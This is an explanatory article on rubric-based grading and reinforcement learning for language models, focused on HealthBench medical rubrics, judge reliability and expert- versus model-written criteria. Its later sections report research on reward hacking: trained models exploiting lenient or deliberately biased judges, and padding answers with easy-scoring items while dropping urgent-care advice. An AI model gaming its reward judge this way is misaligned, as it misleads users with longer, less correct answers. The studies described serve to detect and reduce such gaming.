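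Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another that subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

They also repeated OpenAI's check of the judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had marked. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how accurately the judge identifies criteria that are met and criteria that are not. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 if half the criteria are met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. The judge therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

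Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used a stricter process for *RubricBench* (2026). Two annotators each wrote their own version of a rubric without seeing any answers. Every criterion had to be a yes-or-no question about one requirement, stated or implied. A request for a walking tour for elderly people, for example, implies rest breaks. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and kept only the criteria that had consensus. Each rubric took three people to produce and usually had four to six criteria.

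OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, and Agnoli and colleagues used it to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. But researchers also train models on it. *RAR^2* (2026) uses 4,000 of the conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, and does the same with half of PRBench, a set of 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law. The test questions are new to the model, but the same kind of expert wrote both sets of criteria, so a higher score may partly mean that the model has learned what these rubrics tend to reward.

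### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. Because expert-written rubrics were scarce, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, guided by a reference answer to each question. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the trained model's answers against them.

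Training on rubrics gave a HealthBench score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. In a separate experiment on science questions, training on rubrics improved accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test by up to 7%. The test has an answer key, so the model couldn't have gained by learning what a judge rates highly. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked less well because it left out what each question required.

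In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single overall mark instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights offer more control but can be "brittle".

### What expert-written criteria add

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, tested on 1,000 others, and had the judge give a single overall score in every case.

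| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics led to a score 2.8 points higher than rubrics a model wrote unaided, but this gap may depend on which model writes the rubrics. In another test, with a slightly larger training set, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the physicians' rubrics. The test used physician-written criteria, which should have favoured the model trained on the physicians' rubrics.

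The top score came from combining expert and model work. Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answer as a substitute for expert guidance, so in effect an expert supplied a good answer and a model turned it into criteria. The 1.1-point lead over the physicians' rubrics could easily be chance. Still, if an expert can write one good answer in less time than it takes to write and weight ten criteria, the combined method is a better use of the expert's time.

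Expert-written rubrics have a much larger advantage in tests that involve only judging answers, with no training. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers, selected partly because the worse one looked better, for example by being at least 1.5 times as long. Judges picked the better answer about 58% of the time with model-written rubrics, and their accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with human-written ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that models miss the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria that people include.

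One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics, written by a model, contains a word that a chemist would probably have questioned. The rubric is for a chemistry question about how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility, and it gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work.

The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. RubricBench selects hard pairs of answers, in which one unstated requirement may decide which answer is better. In training, many answers in a batch may differ in more obvious ways, so a rough rubric would rank them well enough. Gunjal and colleagues also used a fairly weak judge, whose mistakes may have hidden some of the benefit of better criteria.

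Other projects try to reduce the need for new expert-written rubrics. Yang and colleagues grouped similar HealthBench criteria from one type of task and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each new question, a model picks the criteria that apply. They report that training on these improves scores on the physicians' original rubrics, so a physician doesn't have to write a rubric for each new question. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model write several rubrics, test them on sample answers, and remove shallow criteria. Training on the resulting rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than that of the strongest competing automated method. They still use expert-written rubrics as the standard for judging the generated ones, by measuring how closely the scores from the two match.

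### When the judge gives credit too easily

A learner that tries thousands of answers can find the ones a judge mistakenly scores too high, whereas random mistakes by the judge would mostly add noise.

Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured undeserved credit with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model appeared to be learning mostly how to get undeserved credit. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

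The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited what the answer only implied, or accepted something that was only on the same topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

The damage from the weak judge also showed in HealthBench scores, which peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain. This casts some doubt on the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in the main comparisons.

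The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a way to tell when to stop training without it. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. While this probability rises, the model is still learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the probability peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or nearly so, so they were not useful for deciding when to stop.

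A judge may also have biases unrelated to the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such biases so that they would know what to look for. In one experiment, any answer that praised itself earned an extra 0.5. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the biased judge.

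Models learned to exploit some of these planted preferences much sooner than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at around step 116, but didn't exploit a preference for self-praise until step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary learning was already reinforcing them, whereas self-praise appeared more often in bad answers. In two of the eight experiments, the model never exploited the planted preference.

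*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. It measures exploitation by checking whether the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family grows during training. A constant gap, where one judge always scores higher by the same amount, doesn't count as exploitation. The comparison could still miss exploitation of a weakness that both judges share.

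### Criteria that nobody wrote

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can't penalise a fault the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training on 78.4% when they weren't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

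A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer, but there are too many ways to be wrong or long-winded to list them all. A model wrote these rubrics. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench were more balanced, but 76% of their weight was still on including things.

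OpenAI now corrects HealthBench scores for length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged more than 4,200 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 64.2, the highest of the five models compared, to 50.9, the lowest.

### When easy points replace important ones

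*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. In the fever example, mentioning trouble breathing and recommending fluids earn a combined 5 points, the same as telling the parent to get urgent care. A model that isn't sure when care is urgent can earn those points from the two easier items instead.

The researchers first edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

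They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used a language model to score it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
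| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that question. Shorter answers were hardly any better, so a length penalty alone would probably not have solved the problem.

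Grouping helped more. The model earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids every penalty. Suppose the doctor puts urgent care, trouble breathing and aspirin in one group worth 12 points and leaves fluids separate, worth 2. The original answer and the padded one both recommend aspirin, so both lose the 12 points and score 2/14 ≈ 0.14. The extra symptoms in the padded answer earn nothing. ProRubric, the paper's own method, has a language model rewrite each group as a single requirement and add a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

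Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria for the same kind of decline. The table supports both explanations. Changing only the formula recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. Most of the loss remained, and faults that no criterion covered could explain much of it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects in the rubric before training, and can be combined with methods that act during training.

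The effect also varies by subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general conversation, but it rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

None of the medical rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. A simpler method, training the model to imitate example answers published with the same rubrics, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and produced an overall HealthBench score about as high as ProRubric's. However, this method lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's stayed at about 65%.
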